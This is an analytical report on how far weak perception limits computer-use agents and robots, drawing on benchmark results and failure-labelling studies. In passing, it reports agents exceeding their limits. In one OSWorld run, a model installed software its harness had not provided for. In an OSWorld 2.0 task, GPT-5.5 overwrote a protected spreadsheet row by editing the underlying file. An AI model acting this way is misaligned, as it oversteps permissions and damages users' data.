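# How far weak machine perception limits autonomous agents and robots

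## How an agent sees and acts, and how to find which part fails

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software as a person does, usually by looking at screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. It is built around a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Models of this kind can also direct robots, using camera images instead of screenshots. Both kinds of agent depend on perception, which has long lagged behind their reasoning. The "perception bottleneck" is the hypothesis that this lag explains most of their errors, so that better perception alone would let them do much more. Competing explanations are that agents plan poorly, have poor memory, or fail to check whether an action worked.

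### One turn at a computer

Suppose an agent has to submit an expense claim through a web form. Its model acts on the computer through a harness, the software that supplies the model's inputs, tools and memory and carries out its actions. OpenAI's developer page *Computer use* describes the basic loop. The harness sends the model the task, runs the actions it returns, and sends back a capture of the updated screen, and the cycle repeats until the model returns no more actions. Google's *Computer use* and Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describe the same loop for their own models.

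The turn starts with a screenshot, which the harness often has to shrink because models accept images only up to a certain size. Anthropic's sample code reduces a 1512-by-982 display to about 88% of its width and height. Shrinking can make small print illegible, so Anthropic's model Claude has a zoom action that returns one region at full resolution. The model then interprets the image, including which fields are full and whether a dialog covers the page. Next it chooses a step, which might be attaching the receipt before pressing Submit.

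The model gives each click as pixel coordinates in the shrunken image. If it places the button at (1200, 800), the harness has to convert that to about (1364, 909) on the real display. Without the conversion, the click misses by well over a hundred pixels, and to an observer the error looks the same as poor aim by the model. Whatever the cause, missed clicks leave forms empty and buttons unpressed, as Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* points out.

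Each turn ends with a new screenshot. If the harness captures the screen before the page has updated, the model gets an outdated image. An up-to-date screenshot helps only if the model uses it, and Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes its actions succeeded without checking. It suggests prompting the model to state, after every step, what the screenshot shows and whether the step worked. Newer versions of the tool also let the model send several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and then a screenshot. If the click lands on empty space, the tool can still return "OK", and the typing goes ahead anyway.

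The harness therefore causes some failures that look like poor perception. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026), a study of the tools that connect agents to graphical programs, traces 88 of 335 failures to tools whose evidence did not match the live screen. A model can read such evidence correctly and still be wrong about what is on the screen.

### One turn of a robot

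A robot goes through a similar cycle with a camera and motors. In its tests of robot control, Anthropic distinguishes four ways a language model can operate a robot. Under direct control, the model sets low-level actions such as torques or forces at each step. It can instead write a program that converts observations into actions while the robot runs. It can give high-level commands, often in ordinary language, to a pretrained policy, a separate controller that has already learned to move the robot. Or it can train such a policy itself and then deploy it.

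In the version with a pretrained policy, the instruction might be to clear a table. The vision-language model receives a camera image, identifies a cup, a plate and a laptop, selects the cup to start with, and sends the command "pick up the cup". The policy that receives this command may be a vision-language-action model, which is trained to turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The policy moves the arm, the camera takes another picture, and the next turn begins.

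The first model might mistake the laptop for a tray, or tell the policy to move the plate while the cup is still on it. The policy might close the gripper two centimetres short. Both models process images of the scene, so a dropped cup is not enough to show which one misjudged it. Delay also matters more with a rolling cup than with a web form, which mostly stays the same while the model computes. Anthropic paused its simulator between model calls because models would otherwise have failed many direct-control tests just by reacting too slowly.

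### Reading, locating and state tracking

Perception in these loops covers three abilities that can fail separately. Reading means identifying what is in an image, such as text, icons or objects, as a person does when telling a number 16 bus from a number 18. Locating means finding where a thing is, precisely enough to click or grasp it, as a person does when fitting a key into a lock. State tracking means knowing over time what has changed, whether an action worked and where the agent is. A cook with good eyesight can still fail at state tracking by forgetting that they salted the soup.

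Agents fail at all three. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) shows one agent making a reading error, entering a formula under Total Hours instead of Total Earned, and another choosing the right menu item but clicking slightly beside it. In *AndroidReality* (2026), a benchmark that deliberately disturbs phone apps, some agents showed the third kind of failure. When the phone silently dropped or delayed a tap, they continued with the next step of their plan as if the tap had worked.

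Much of the disagreement over the perception bottleneck is about whether state tracking counts as perception. One can argue that it does, because the next screenshot contains the evidence of a failed click and an agent that saw properly would notice it. The counterargument is that no single screenshot shows a change. To notice a change, the agent needs a memory of the earlier screen and an expectation of what the click should have done, which sharper images don't provide.

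The share of failures attributed to perception depends heavily on how perception is defined. In *GUITAR*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of agents on phone apps and websites. They classed 27.3% as "state perception failures", chiefly failures to notice what an action had changed. Another 28.7% were failures to tell whether the task was finished, which is arguably state tracking too. Perception accounts for 56% of the failures if both groups count. If neither does, none of the named categories is mainly about seeing, and misread text and missed targets could fall only under the 14.6% marked "others".

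### What makes a part a bottleneck

A part limits an agent to the extent that fixing that part alone would raise the agent's success rate. If *S* is the agent's present success rate and *S*ₚ is its rate with part *p* working perfectly and everything else unchanged, the part's limiting effect is *S*ₚ − *S*.

The gains from fixing perception and fixing planning separately do not add up to the gain from fixing both. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, the agent sees correctly on 98% of them and plans correctly on 98%, errors are independent, and any single error ruins the run. The agent then succeeds about 13% of the time (0.98 to the power of 100). Perfecting either perception or planning raises that to 36%, a gain of 23 points, while perfecting both gains 87 points. About 40 of those 87 points appear only when both are fixed. Real agents recover from some errors, which makes the effect less extreme,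 but there is still no single figure for the share of failures that comes from perception.

The definition also depends on which success one measures. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on puzzle games played through ordinary clicks and drags. In one game the player moves screws between holes to free boards, and filling the last free hole can make the level unsolvable without any notice to the player. The researchers had GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, continue from 24 of these dead ends. In two thirds of the runs the agent explained the rejected moves as execution errors, such as a screw that had failed to move, and tried other targets. Only 8 of the 24 runs recovered. When the researchers told the agent in one sentence, truthfully, that the board required recovery, 23 did.

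Recognising the state was plainly the bottleneck for recovering but not for winning, since none of the runs went on to complete the level. In most of the runs that recovered, the agent created a new dead end.

### Four tests and their weaknesses

The most familiar method is to read the records of failed runs and label each with a cause. Two labels recur throughout this field. In a grounding error, the agent intends the right target but acts on the wrong place or control. In a planning error, it sees correctly but chooses a wrong goal, order of steps or strategy. Telling them apart requires evidence of what the agent intended, so Choi and colleagues accept a grounding error only where the model's written reasoning names the correct target. Not all models provide this evidence by default. Google's Gemini 3 models return a statement of intent with each action, while the Claude models that support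 Anthropic's newest tool omit their thinking text unless the developer asks for a summary.

Labelling errors shows which ones occur and in what kind of software, but it is a poor guide to what would happen without them, because a failed run usually contains several. When Choi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, their four error labels applied to 83%, 73%, 67% and 28% of all tasks, or about three labels per failure. They then gave the agent an error detector and a memory of cropped screenshots from recorded runs. Misreadings of the visible screen fell from 73.1% of tasks to 32.3%. Success rose from 18.3% to 27.2%, a real gain but much smaller than the fall in misreadings might suggest.

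Labels also depend on who assigns them. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had three annotators judge 1,128 runs, and all three agreed on only 75% of them, even on the simple question of whether the run passed or failed. An agent's design can make labeling harder. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that when one model handles everything from pixels to action, it becomes hard to know whether vision or reasoning failed. They add that a failure often becomes visible somewhere other than where it began.

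A perfect-perception test measures how much an agent's perception limits it by replacing that perception with true information from the simulator. For example, the model might get a list of every object and its coordinates instead of a camera image. If the agent then succeeds much more often, its perception was limiting it. The method needs a world whose true state the experimenter can query, so it suits simulated robots and games better than live websites.

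The list also replaces more than perception. Whoever writes it decides what to include, and leaving out irrelevant objects does part of the planning for the agent. If the list notes that the cup has moved since the last turn, it provides state tracking as well. Extra text can also make agents perform worse. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues gave agents written guidance on the screens where they most often failed, the share of correct steps rose by 2.8 points on average, but guidance on every screen lowered it by 3.2 points. That guidance concerned what to do next rather than what was visible, but the same caution applies when a perfect-perception test finds no improvement. Perception may not have been the problem, or the model may have handled the list badly.

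Real software rarely provides the kind of list a simulator does, but it often gives agents an alternative to pixels. One such alternative is the accessibility tree, a text description of the controls on a screen, made for screen readers. An entry might give a control's type, its name and whether it is active. OpenAI offers developers one tool that works through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and another that reads page text and operates the page's controls. Running the same task both ways gives an estimate of how much worse an agent performs when it works from pixels.

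But the second interface usually changes how the agent acts as well as what it sees. An agent that can name a button doesn't have to aim a click at it, and one command may replace a dozen clicks. The descriptions can also have gaps. Chen and colleagues note that structured text is precise where software exposes it reliably but loses its advantage on streamed or heavily rendered screens.

In *LongPuzzleBench*, permission to write code raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 71.1% of objectives to 88.3%. With that permission, only 8.5% of its steps were ordinary looking and clicking. The rest included analysing screenshots pixel by pixel and using programs to search for solutions. The comparison does not show how much of the 17-point gain came from better reading of the screen and how much from better planning. GPT-6-Astra, a stronger model, scored 91.7% with or without that permission.

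The fourth method is to compare models before and after a vision upgrade. It comes closest of the four to the practical question because it measures how much a real improvement in vision helps on real tasks. Its weakness is that developers seldom change vision alone. A new release usually reasons differently too, and the harness may also change. For example, Anthropic's older computer-use tool left zoom off by default and the current one turns it on, so a developer who updates the model and the tool together improves the agent's vision in two ways. Text-only tasks are a useful control. If the new model improves just as much on those, better vision probably explains little of the gain.

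### The greyed-out button

In the expense form example, the Submit button is grey because a required field further down the page, out of view, is empty. The agent clicks the button, nothing happens, and it keeps clicking until it runs out of steps.

One labeller calls this a perception failure because the button was visibly grey and the agent treated it as active. Sun and colleagues classify missed visual cues as perception errors. A second labeller calls it a planning failure because any sensible plan would have changed after two useless clicks. That label also fits the scheme, which lists repetitive loops among reasoning and planning errors.

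The third sees a failure to check, because the first click did not change the screen and the agent didn't notice. Studies classify this failure differently. Zhang, Bai and colleagues count insensitivity to the result of an action as a perception failure, while Choi and colleagues put an agent that assumes a failed action succeeded under "cognitive failure". Choi and colleagues' instructions to their automated labeller also list repeated clicks on the correct target with no change on screen as a grounding error. That allows a fourth answer here, although every click landed where it should.

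All of these labels are defensible, and studying the recording further won't show which is right, but rerunning the episode with different hints might. If the agent looks for the empty field once it is told that the button is inactive, reading was limiting it. If it only needs to be told that its last click changed nothing, checking was limiting it. If it keeps clicking after both hints and recovers only when told to look for missing fields, the weakness is in planning, or in a harness that gave no sign that the page continued below. Each hint may also be enough on its own, in which case every labeller identified a real bottleneck and it would be meaningless to assign each one a percentage of the failure.

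## Desktop agents: from missed clicks to lost instructions

In 2024, desktop agents often planned a sensible step and then clicked in the wrong place. By 2026, the leading models rarely misclicked, and more of their failures came from forgetting requirements and not checking their work. Much of the evidence for this shift comes from one benchmark, OSWorld, and its successors.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu Linux desktop. The tasks came from forums, tutorials and the researchers' own experience, and used programs such as Chrome, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. After each attempt, a script checked the final state of the machine, for example a saved file, so an agent could take any route to the result. Thirty of the tasks were impossible, and the correct response was to report that they could not be done.

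Computer science students who were new to the software completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes. The best agent, which used GPT-4 and worked from accessibility trees, completed 12.24%. No agent that saw only screenshots completed more than 5.8%.

### What the 75% figure counted

Xie and colleagues looked at 550 failed runs by agents built on GPT-4V, an early OpenAI vision model, and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. A run with one stray click and a plan that would have failed anyway would also count toward that figure, so it doesn't measure how often misclicks caused the failure. The sample also mixed runs with different inputs, and the paper gives no percentages for other kinds of error.

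Many of the misclicks were probably still serious. The agents described correct, detailed steps in their code comments, then clicked the wrong coordinates. They had only 15 steps per task, and some wasted steps missing a target, adjusting and missing again. Others accidentally opened a pop-up or an unrelated program and could not get back to the task. In an experiment on about a tenth of the tasks, agents that worked from screenshots alone did better with higher-resolution images.

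Even then, agents failed for reasons other than poor aim. In one task, an agent had to reduce the brightness of a picture in GIMP. It didn't know which menu held the setting, so it tried menus at random until it ran out of steps.

In another experiment, the researchers put numbered boxes on the controls, which let the agent pick a target by number instead of aiming at it. They took 28 tasks on which this agent succeeded about half the time, then moved or shrank the windows or cluttered the screen with irrelevant programs. Performance fell by 60% to 80%. The agent could switch between windows, but it failed at simple fixes such as maximising one.

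### From 12% to 83%

By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the OSWorld benchmark. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that created OSWorld, released the corrected version in July 2025 after about ten people spent two months working through more than 300 pieces of feedback.

Better vision probably explains part of the rise, and a later section examines one such upgrade, in Claude Opus 4.7. But agents can also raise their scores without seeing better. Epoch AI, a research group that inspected every task, found that about 15% need only a terminal, where the user types commands. In roughly another 30%, scripts can replace much of the clicking. For example, a short program can do the task of filling each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 installed software for editing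 spreadsheets even though its harness had not given it a tool for running code.

The July 2025 update also changed most of the task instructions, and the OSWorld team had changed about 10% more by the time of Epoch AI's review. Repairing a broken task can raise scores even if no agent improves. The reviewers still found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. Agents clearly got much better at OSWorld, but we can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement was in reading the screen and locating items on it.

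### An audit of 150 failed runs

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures, 57 from OSWorld-Verified and 93 from four web benchmarks. They first checked whether each agent had really failed. In 16 runs the agent had completed the task and the scoring script was wrong, in seven the task was broken, and in five the record was unclear, which left 122 genuine failures.

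For each of these, the researchers labelled the earliest error that made the run unsuccessful, even if a later mistake was more conspicuous:

| Type of error | Failures | Share of 122 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Checking and feedback | 48 | 39.3% |
| Planning | 43 | 35.2% |
| Execution | 17 | 13.9% |
| Ambiguous or outside the scheme | 14 | 11.5% |

Only nine of the execution errors were grounding errors. In 36 of the checking failures, the agent repeated an action that had changed nothing. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". The planning errors included 18 violations of the task's requirements and 20 loops in which the agent could not find another approach.

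Grounding errors therefore account for about 7% of failures here, whereas misclicks appeared in over 75% of the 2024 runs. Much of this difference could come from how errors were counted. For example, an agent might miss a button by a few pixels, not notice that nothing happened, and click the same spot until its steps run out. Xie and colleagues would count this as an inaccurate click. Dong and colleagues might well count it as a feedback failure, because one better-aimed click would have saved the run.

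Perception figures are still high in studies that count every error. Choi and colleagues, for example, found misreadings of the screen in 73% of OSWorld tasks. And if perception includes noticing that an action had no effect, the 36 cases of repetition raise the audit's count of perception failures from nine to 45, or 37% of genuine failures.

The labels are uncertain. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, labelled all 150 runs. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.71 on whether a failure was genuine but only 0.41 on its cause. The human groups scored 0.59 on the runs they reviewed. With agreement this low, the difference between 39% for checking and 35% for planning means little. Labelling disagreement is less likely to explain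 the gap between either figure and 7%.

The audit is also a poor guide to the newest agents, because its 93 web runs came from a dataset published in April 2025. Only 47 of the genuine failures occurred on the desktop, and the breakdown by cause combines them with 75 failures on websites.

### Tasks that take hours

The original OSWorld tasks were mostly short, so agents had few chances to forget an instruction. XLANG Lab and its collaborators addressed this in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a guide to the reimbursement portal, matching receipts in an inbox to bank charges, and recovering employee details from an earlier report. Partway through, a new email changes the task. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that the agent should raise with the user.

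The benchmark checks an average of 27 points per task. In June 2026, the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, got every point right on 20.6% of tasks and had an average partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0% of tasks. These results predate Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

The XLANG team concluded that basic control of the screen was no longer the main problem. It found that agents drop requirements, miss information that arrives during the task, guess when they should ask, and skip checks. In one purchase-order task, chat messages arrive while the agent is working and twice change the rules, including the budget and the limits on vendors. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one person's approval.

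Agents also did little to repair their mistakes. Recovery and repair took up less than 7% of the activity of each model the team analysed.

Small weaknesses, including occasional misreadings, could produce much of the drop from 83.5% to 20.6% just because the new tasks are longer, so the drop alone does not prove that a new kind of error now dominates. OSWorld runs average about 30 steps, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 on the new tasks. An agent that completes 83.5% of 30-step tasks, with the same risk of a fatal error at every step, would complete about 15% of 318-step tasks. This estimate is rough, because real errors are not spread that evenly and agents recover from some of them.

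The claim that agents lose track of instructions therefore depends on the team's reading of individual runs, and the team gives examples, not a full count of causes. The team also tagged every task with the kinds of difficulty it contains, and some of those results complicate its conclusion about basic screen control.

### Fine detail and moving targets

Of the 108 tasks, 45 are tagged "visual-spatial precision", such as rebuilding a metal bracket in a design program from an engineering drawing. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9% of the available credit on these tasks, compared with about 49% across the whole benchmark. It earned slightly more, 45% or 46%, on tasks whose requirements change partway through, which the XLANG team lists among the agents' weakest areas. For this model, tasks that depend on visual detail were at least as hard as some that depend on keeping track of instructions.

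GPT-5.5 did not show this weakness, scoring 51.2% on the visual-spatial tasks and 49.5% overall. But 78% of its effort went into code, files and programming interfaces. Because a program can place objects precisely without visual input, the score is weak evidence of good vision.

Many tasks combine several difficulties, so Opus 4.7's lower score is not clear evidence of bad vision either. In the bracket task, agents read dimensions from the drawing and built a plausible part with the wrong geometry. The team attributes the error to the agents losing track of how the dimensions related to the part's features. A sharper view of the finished part might have exposed the error, but only if the agents had compared it with the drawing.

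Six tasks involve "streaming interaction", in which the screen keeps changing while the agent computes. On a travel-booking site, for example, a promotional pop-up drifts across the page. The agent clicks where its screenshot showed the close button, but the pop-up has already moved.

The XLANG team calls this a timing failure. A faster model or more frequent screenshots might prevent it, but higher resolution would not. It limits agents that see the screen as a series of stills, but its effect in this benchmark is small, since solving all six tasks could raise the completion rate by at most 5.6 percentage points.

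Perception may matter more in tasks that people find easy. Of the tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. The team attributes this to short tasks that need quick reactions or a visual check of the result. The leading models may therefore be good at clicking on a still page but weak at these more demanding uses of sight.

### Better pointing, similar results

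*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on clicking. The NVIDIA researchers divided 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals that agents must complete in order. An AI judge decided whether each step made progress towards a subgoal.

| Model | Clicks that made progress | Drags and pointer movements that made progress | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 76.7% |
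| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.9% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.7% | 51.6% | 32.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 41.9% | 38.7% | 39.3% |
| Minimax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 28.9% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was much better than Opus 4.7 with the pointer, especially at dragging, but it completed only one percentage point more of the tasks, or about three tasks. It averaged 67 steps instead of 99, so better pointing seems to have saved steps more than it turned failures into successes. The models differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive, but if missed clicks and drags had been the main cause of Opus 4.7's failures, Opus 4.8 would probably have completed many more tasks.

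Results for Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model with downloadable weights, also suggest that good clicking is not enough. Its clicks made progress almost as often as GPT-5.6-Sol's, but it completed less than half as many tasks.

Some models still miss clicks. Wang and colleagues found that Minimax M3 frequently clicked the wrong coordinates, for instance when trying to close a window. The same model scores 75.2% on OSWorld, so a high score there does not guarantee accurate clicking on other tasks. The shift away from grounding errors is clearest among the strongest models.

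The step-by-step figures are less precise than they look. The judge scored 74.7 out of 100 for agreement with human labels on progress, while a second human scored 94.1. The 7.5% of Opus 4.8's clicks that made no progress include planning errors, such as accurately clicking the wrong menu, as well as misses.

### Why failure counts disagree

Smaller studies of screen agents attribute very different shares of failures to perception. For *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 249 smartphone requests from people aged 59 to 84. They tested 130 of these in live apps and examined all 63 failures by AutoGLM, an agent built for phones. Only two were errors of vision or of carrying out an action. In 36 the agent misunderstood the request or failed to recognise what it could not do, and in 21 it planned badly or lost track of the task.

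The wording of the requests helps to explain this result. Given "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it", the agent has to work out what to do. When the researchers rewrote 100 requests as clear commands, AutoGLM's successes rose from 37 to 61. This comparison is stronger evidence than the labels because the tasks and apps stayed the same.

*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated shopping, video and map websites. The agents received an accessibility tree with each screenshot and could select a control by its identifier, which left little room for missed clicks. In the version with ordinary written instructions, 90.2% of the analysed failures were failures to match the request to a suitable item on the site. The researchers classify these mismatches under "context grounding", although choosing the wrong product has little in common with clicking beside the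 right button.

Researchers also label failures differently. Dong and colleagues would probably classify many of the "state perception failures" in *GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues) under feedback, and Zhan and colleagues would classify them under planning and state tracking.

| Study | Setting | What the researchers counted | Result for seeing or aiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Linux desktop | Any inaccurate click in a failed run | Over 75% |
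| Dong and colleagues | Desktop and websites | Earliest decisive error | 7.4% for grounding |
| Zhan and colleagues | Phone apps, requests in older people's own words | Primary cause | 3.2% for vision and action |
| Chen, Yi and colleagues | Simulated websites with accessibility trees | Category of failure | 9.8% for everything except mismatched items |
| Zhang, Bai and colleagues | Phone apps and websites | Category of failure | 27.3%, mostly unnoticed changes |

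In *PLOVER*, Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to repair failures instead of only labelling them. They started with 38 OSWorld-Verified tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed in earlier tests. Without help, an agent in their system fell short on 26 of them. An expert guided it through these with short hints, marks on the screenshot or small edits to its plan. One hint was to use the supplier menu on the left instead of the archived list. With about two interventions per task, results improved on 23 tasks, including 17 that became complete successes.

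The researchers conclude that many failures are local breakdowns in grounding, in interpreting the screen or in continuing the task. This allows for a larger role for perception than the *ElderBench* count does, but the experiment cannot separate the causes, because a hint about which menu to use both corrects the agent's view of the screen and tells it what to do next. The expert was the paper's first author, so the results show what skilled help can achieve rather than what ordinary users would manage. Some of the 26 tasks might have succeeded on another unaided attempt, as 12 of the original 38 had already done.

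### Is computer use solved?

The argument that it nearly is starts with Claude Opus 4.8's score of 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, well above the human score of 72%. Some of the remaining failures may not be the agent's fault. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of tasks, and Dong and colleagues concluded that 10 of the 57 OSWorld failures they audited were scoring errors or broken tasks. Harder tests also offer some support. Seven models completed more than 70% of the *OSWorld-Pro* tasks, which involve between three and four programs on average. One of them, GPT-5.6-Luna, did so for about 50 cents per task.

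The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. The human score comes from students who didn't know the software and who were tested on the tasks before XLANG Lab corrected them. Almost half of the tasks also need little clicking, so a high score partly reflects skill with code.

The main objection is that much real work takes longer than the tasks in older benchmarks. The XLANG team argues that the older scores, which make desktop use look largely solved, overstate progress because those tasks are short and narrow. Two people independently carried out each *OSWorld 2.0* task during its development, while the best agent fully completed about one in five. Each attempt by that agent cost about $72, or roughly $350 per completed task.

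The two sides are partly judging different tasks. The best models are close to solving short tasks in common programs, but in mid-2026 they still failed most tasks that take a person more than an hour.

Several of the organisations involved have something to gain. Anthropic and OpenAI sell agents that use computers, so scoring above the human score helps their marketing. NVIDIA sells the chips that many AI models run on, and its researchers also work on training data for computer-use agents. XLANG Lab is a university group, but its new benchmark attracts more attention if the leading models do badly on it.

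## The same software task through pixels, text and commands

If poor perception is what mainly holds agents back, an agent that doesn't have to look at the screen should do much better than one that does. This is easy to test in software, because typed commands can often produce the same result as a series of clicks. For example, a person can rename a file by right-clicking its icon or by typing one line in a terminal.

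### 440 tasks, two sets of controls

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, ran this test on 440 desktop tasks in 18 programs, including the sound editor Audacity, the design program FreeCAD and parts of LibreOffice. They started with tasks from *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark that checks only a program's final state. They rewrote the instructions to describe only the desired result, removed tasks that made sense through only one interface, and added others to balance the set. They then tested both kinds of agent with the same instructions, starting files and checking scripts.

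The screen agents saw screenshots and could only click, drag, scroll and type. The command-line agents used CLI-Anything, a collection of packages that each turn one program's functions into text commands, which the researchers call skills. These agents could inspect files but were told not to edit them directly or with their own scripts, so that the test would not measure coding ability.

The screen agents did better. GPT-5.4 passed 59.1% of the tasks through the screen. The best command-line agent passed 48.2%, even though it ran on a newer model, GPT-5.5, inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Three models took the test both ways, and all of them did about twice as well with the screen:

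| Model | Passed through the screen | Passed through commands |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |

*OpenComputer* had already found the same ranking on 343 tasks suited to commands, with screen agents passing more of them than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Commands are faster, though. In the 440-task study, the best command-line agent averaged 188 seconds per task and the best screen agent averaged 456.

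The researchers read 80 failed runs from the best agent on each side and assigned each run one main cause of failure. On the command line, 93.8% of the failures came from missing or inadequate skills. In one FreeCAD task, the agent had to relabel four objects, found no working command for it, and declared the task infeasible.

Of the failures on the screen side, 61.3% were in workflow execution, such as doing steps in the wrong order, missing a confirmation or stopping too early. The other 38.7% were failures to find the right control. Only this second group is close to a perception problem, and even there the agent may not know which menu to open. The two groups also include failures to check the result. In one such run, the agent correctly created three labels in Audacity, clicked through an export dialog and stopped, but no file had been exported.

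### Filling in the missing commands

The command-line agents lost mostly because their tools were incomplete, so the first result is little evidence of how much sight matters. The original skills could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual conditions in the checking scripts. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare the skills with the scripts, then add or repair commands until the skills could satisfy every condition.

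With the repaired skills, the same agent passed 69.3% of the tasks. Its score in Obsidian, a note-taking program, and Zotero, a reference manager, rose from 22.4% to 81.6%. Overall, it now led the best screen agent, GPT-5.4, by 10.2 points, equal to a quarter of the tasks GPT-5.4 had failed.

That lead probably overstates the command line's advantage. The repairs relied on knowledge of what the scripts would check, which no agent has in ordinary use, and the researchers present the result as a diagnosis, not a fair contest. The command-line agent also had the newer model. But commands create difficulties of their own, which could hide some of the benefit of not having to look at the screen. In another FreeCAD task, an agent using the original skills made a sphere and named it Planet. The script checked for the internal name Sphere, which the program's menu would have filled in automatically.

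Even with a command for every condition and no screen to misread, the agent failed 30.7% of the tasks. Its score on spreadsheets fell from 47.2% to 41.7% after the repairs. Its score on web tasks stayed at 35.3%, while GPT-5.4 scored 88.2% using the screen.

The researchers then tested whether screen agents fail because they don't know the steps. For 176 tasks, they spelled out the procedure, including menu paths, confirmations and the order of actions. GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, a gain of one task, though it finished about 20% faster.

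This is hard to reconcile with the failure labels. If most runs failed because the agent couldn't work out the right steps, giving it the steps should have prevented many of those failures. The agent may instead have been clicking the wrong controls, losing its place in the sequence, or stopping without checking. Clicking the wrong control is a perception failure, and so is losing its place if state tracking counts as perception. The labels may therefore understate perception's role in these tasks.

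### Operating a phone without its screen

Android phones also accept typed commands through a developer tool called the Android Debug Bridge. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents only this tool, without screenshots or an accessibility tree. They compared these agents with screen-using agents on two sets of phone tasks, AndroidWorld and MobileWorld.

Working from the command line, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 71.8% of AndroidWorld tasks, against 69.3% for the best screen agent the researchers ran themselves. On MobileWorld, where tasks are longer and more often involve several apps, the scores were 51.9% and 43.2%. The researchers argue that the interface produces the advantage. But the command-line agent used one of the strongest models available at the time, while the best screen agent used a specialised model with 32 billion parameters.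 Command-line agents with weaker models, including Codex-based ones, trailed that screen agent on both benchmarks, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

The gap was much wider on 45 tasks that the researchers designed to suit commands, such as listing every expense above the user's average. Command-line agents completed 61% to 69% of these and screen agents 22% to 33%. Poor sight may explain little of that difference, because one database query gives the answer, while even a person with perfect eyesight would have to scroll through all the expenses and add them up.

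The most common failure for both kinds of agent was departing from what the task specified. This applied to 87% of failed command-line runs and 73% of failed screen runs on the AndroidWorld tasks that both could do. Screen agents were more likely to repeat steps and stop early, while command-line agents more often checked their work poorly or did something that didn't match their own reasoning.

Some tasks require vision, no matter what other tools the agent has. Gu and colleagues could not find a command-line solution for 13 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks. These 13 involve things like copying a receipt from a photo or drawing freehand.

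### The same page at a different size

Another way to isolate perception is to keep the task the same and change only how it looks. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) took 390 steps from recorded web sessions and showed each page in four ways: unchanged, at 70% zoom, with smaller text, and with a different style and button order. For each test, a model saw one screenshot and had to click one target, which required hardly any planning or memory.

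The instructions came in two forms. One named the target, as in "click the Submit button", and the other described its position, as in "click the button above Email". The table gives the share of clicks that hit the target:

| Model | Named target, normal size | Named target, 70% zoom | Target described by position, normal size | Target described by position, 70% zoom |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
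| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |

Zooming out lowered click accuracy by 3 to 8 points, though the models still hit most named targets. These small losses add up over a task. If UI-TARS had to make ten correct clicks in a row and couldn't recover from a miss, its chance of success would fall from about 39% at normal size to 19% at 70% zoom.

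When the view was zoomed out, models sometimes clicked where the target had been at normal size, which suggests that they had partly learned positions instead of locating the target. Changing the style did not significantly reduce accuracy on average, but in 15% of cases it turned a hit into a miss or, almost as often, a miss into a hit.

Describing the target by its position lowered scores far more, by between 27 and 56 points. It is debatable whether this is a failure of sight. When UI-TARS wrote out its reasoning before clicking, its loss shrank from 63 points to 49, so the model had been receiving at least some of the necessary information without using it. Such instructions are rarer in practice because agents usually choose their own targets and can name them. But agents still have to work out where a control is relative to other elements when it has no text of its own. One model, told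 to click the "First Name" text box, clicked the words "First Name" above it.

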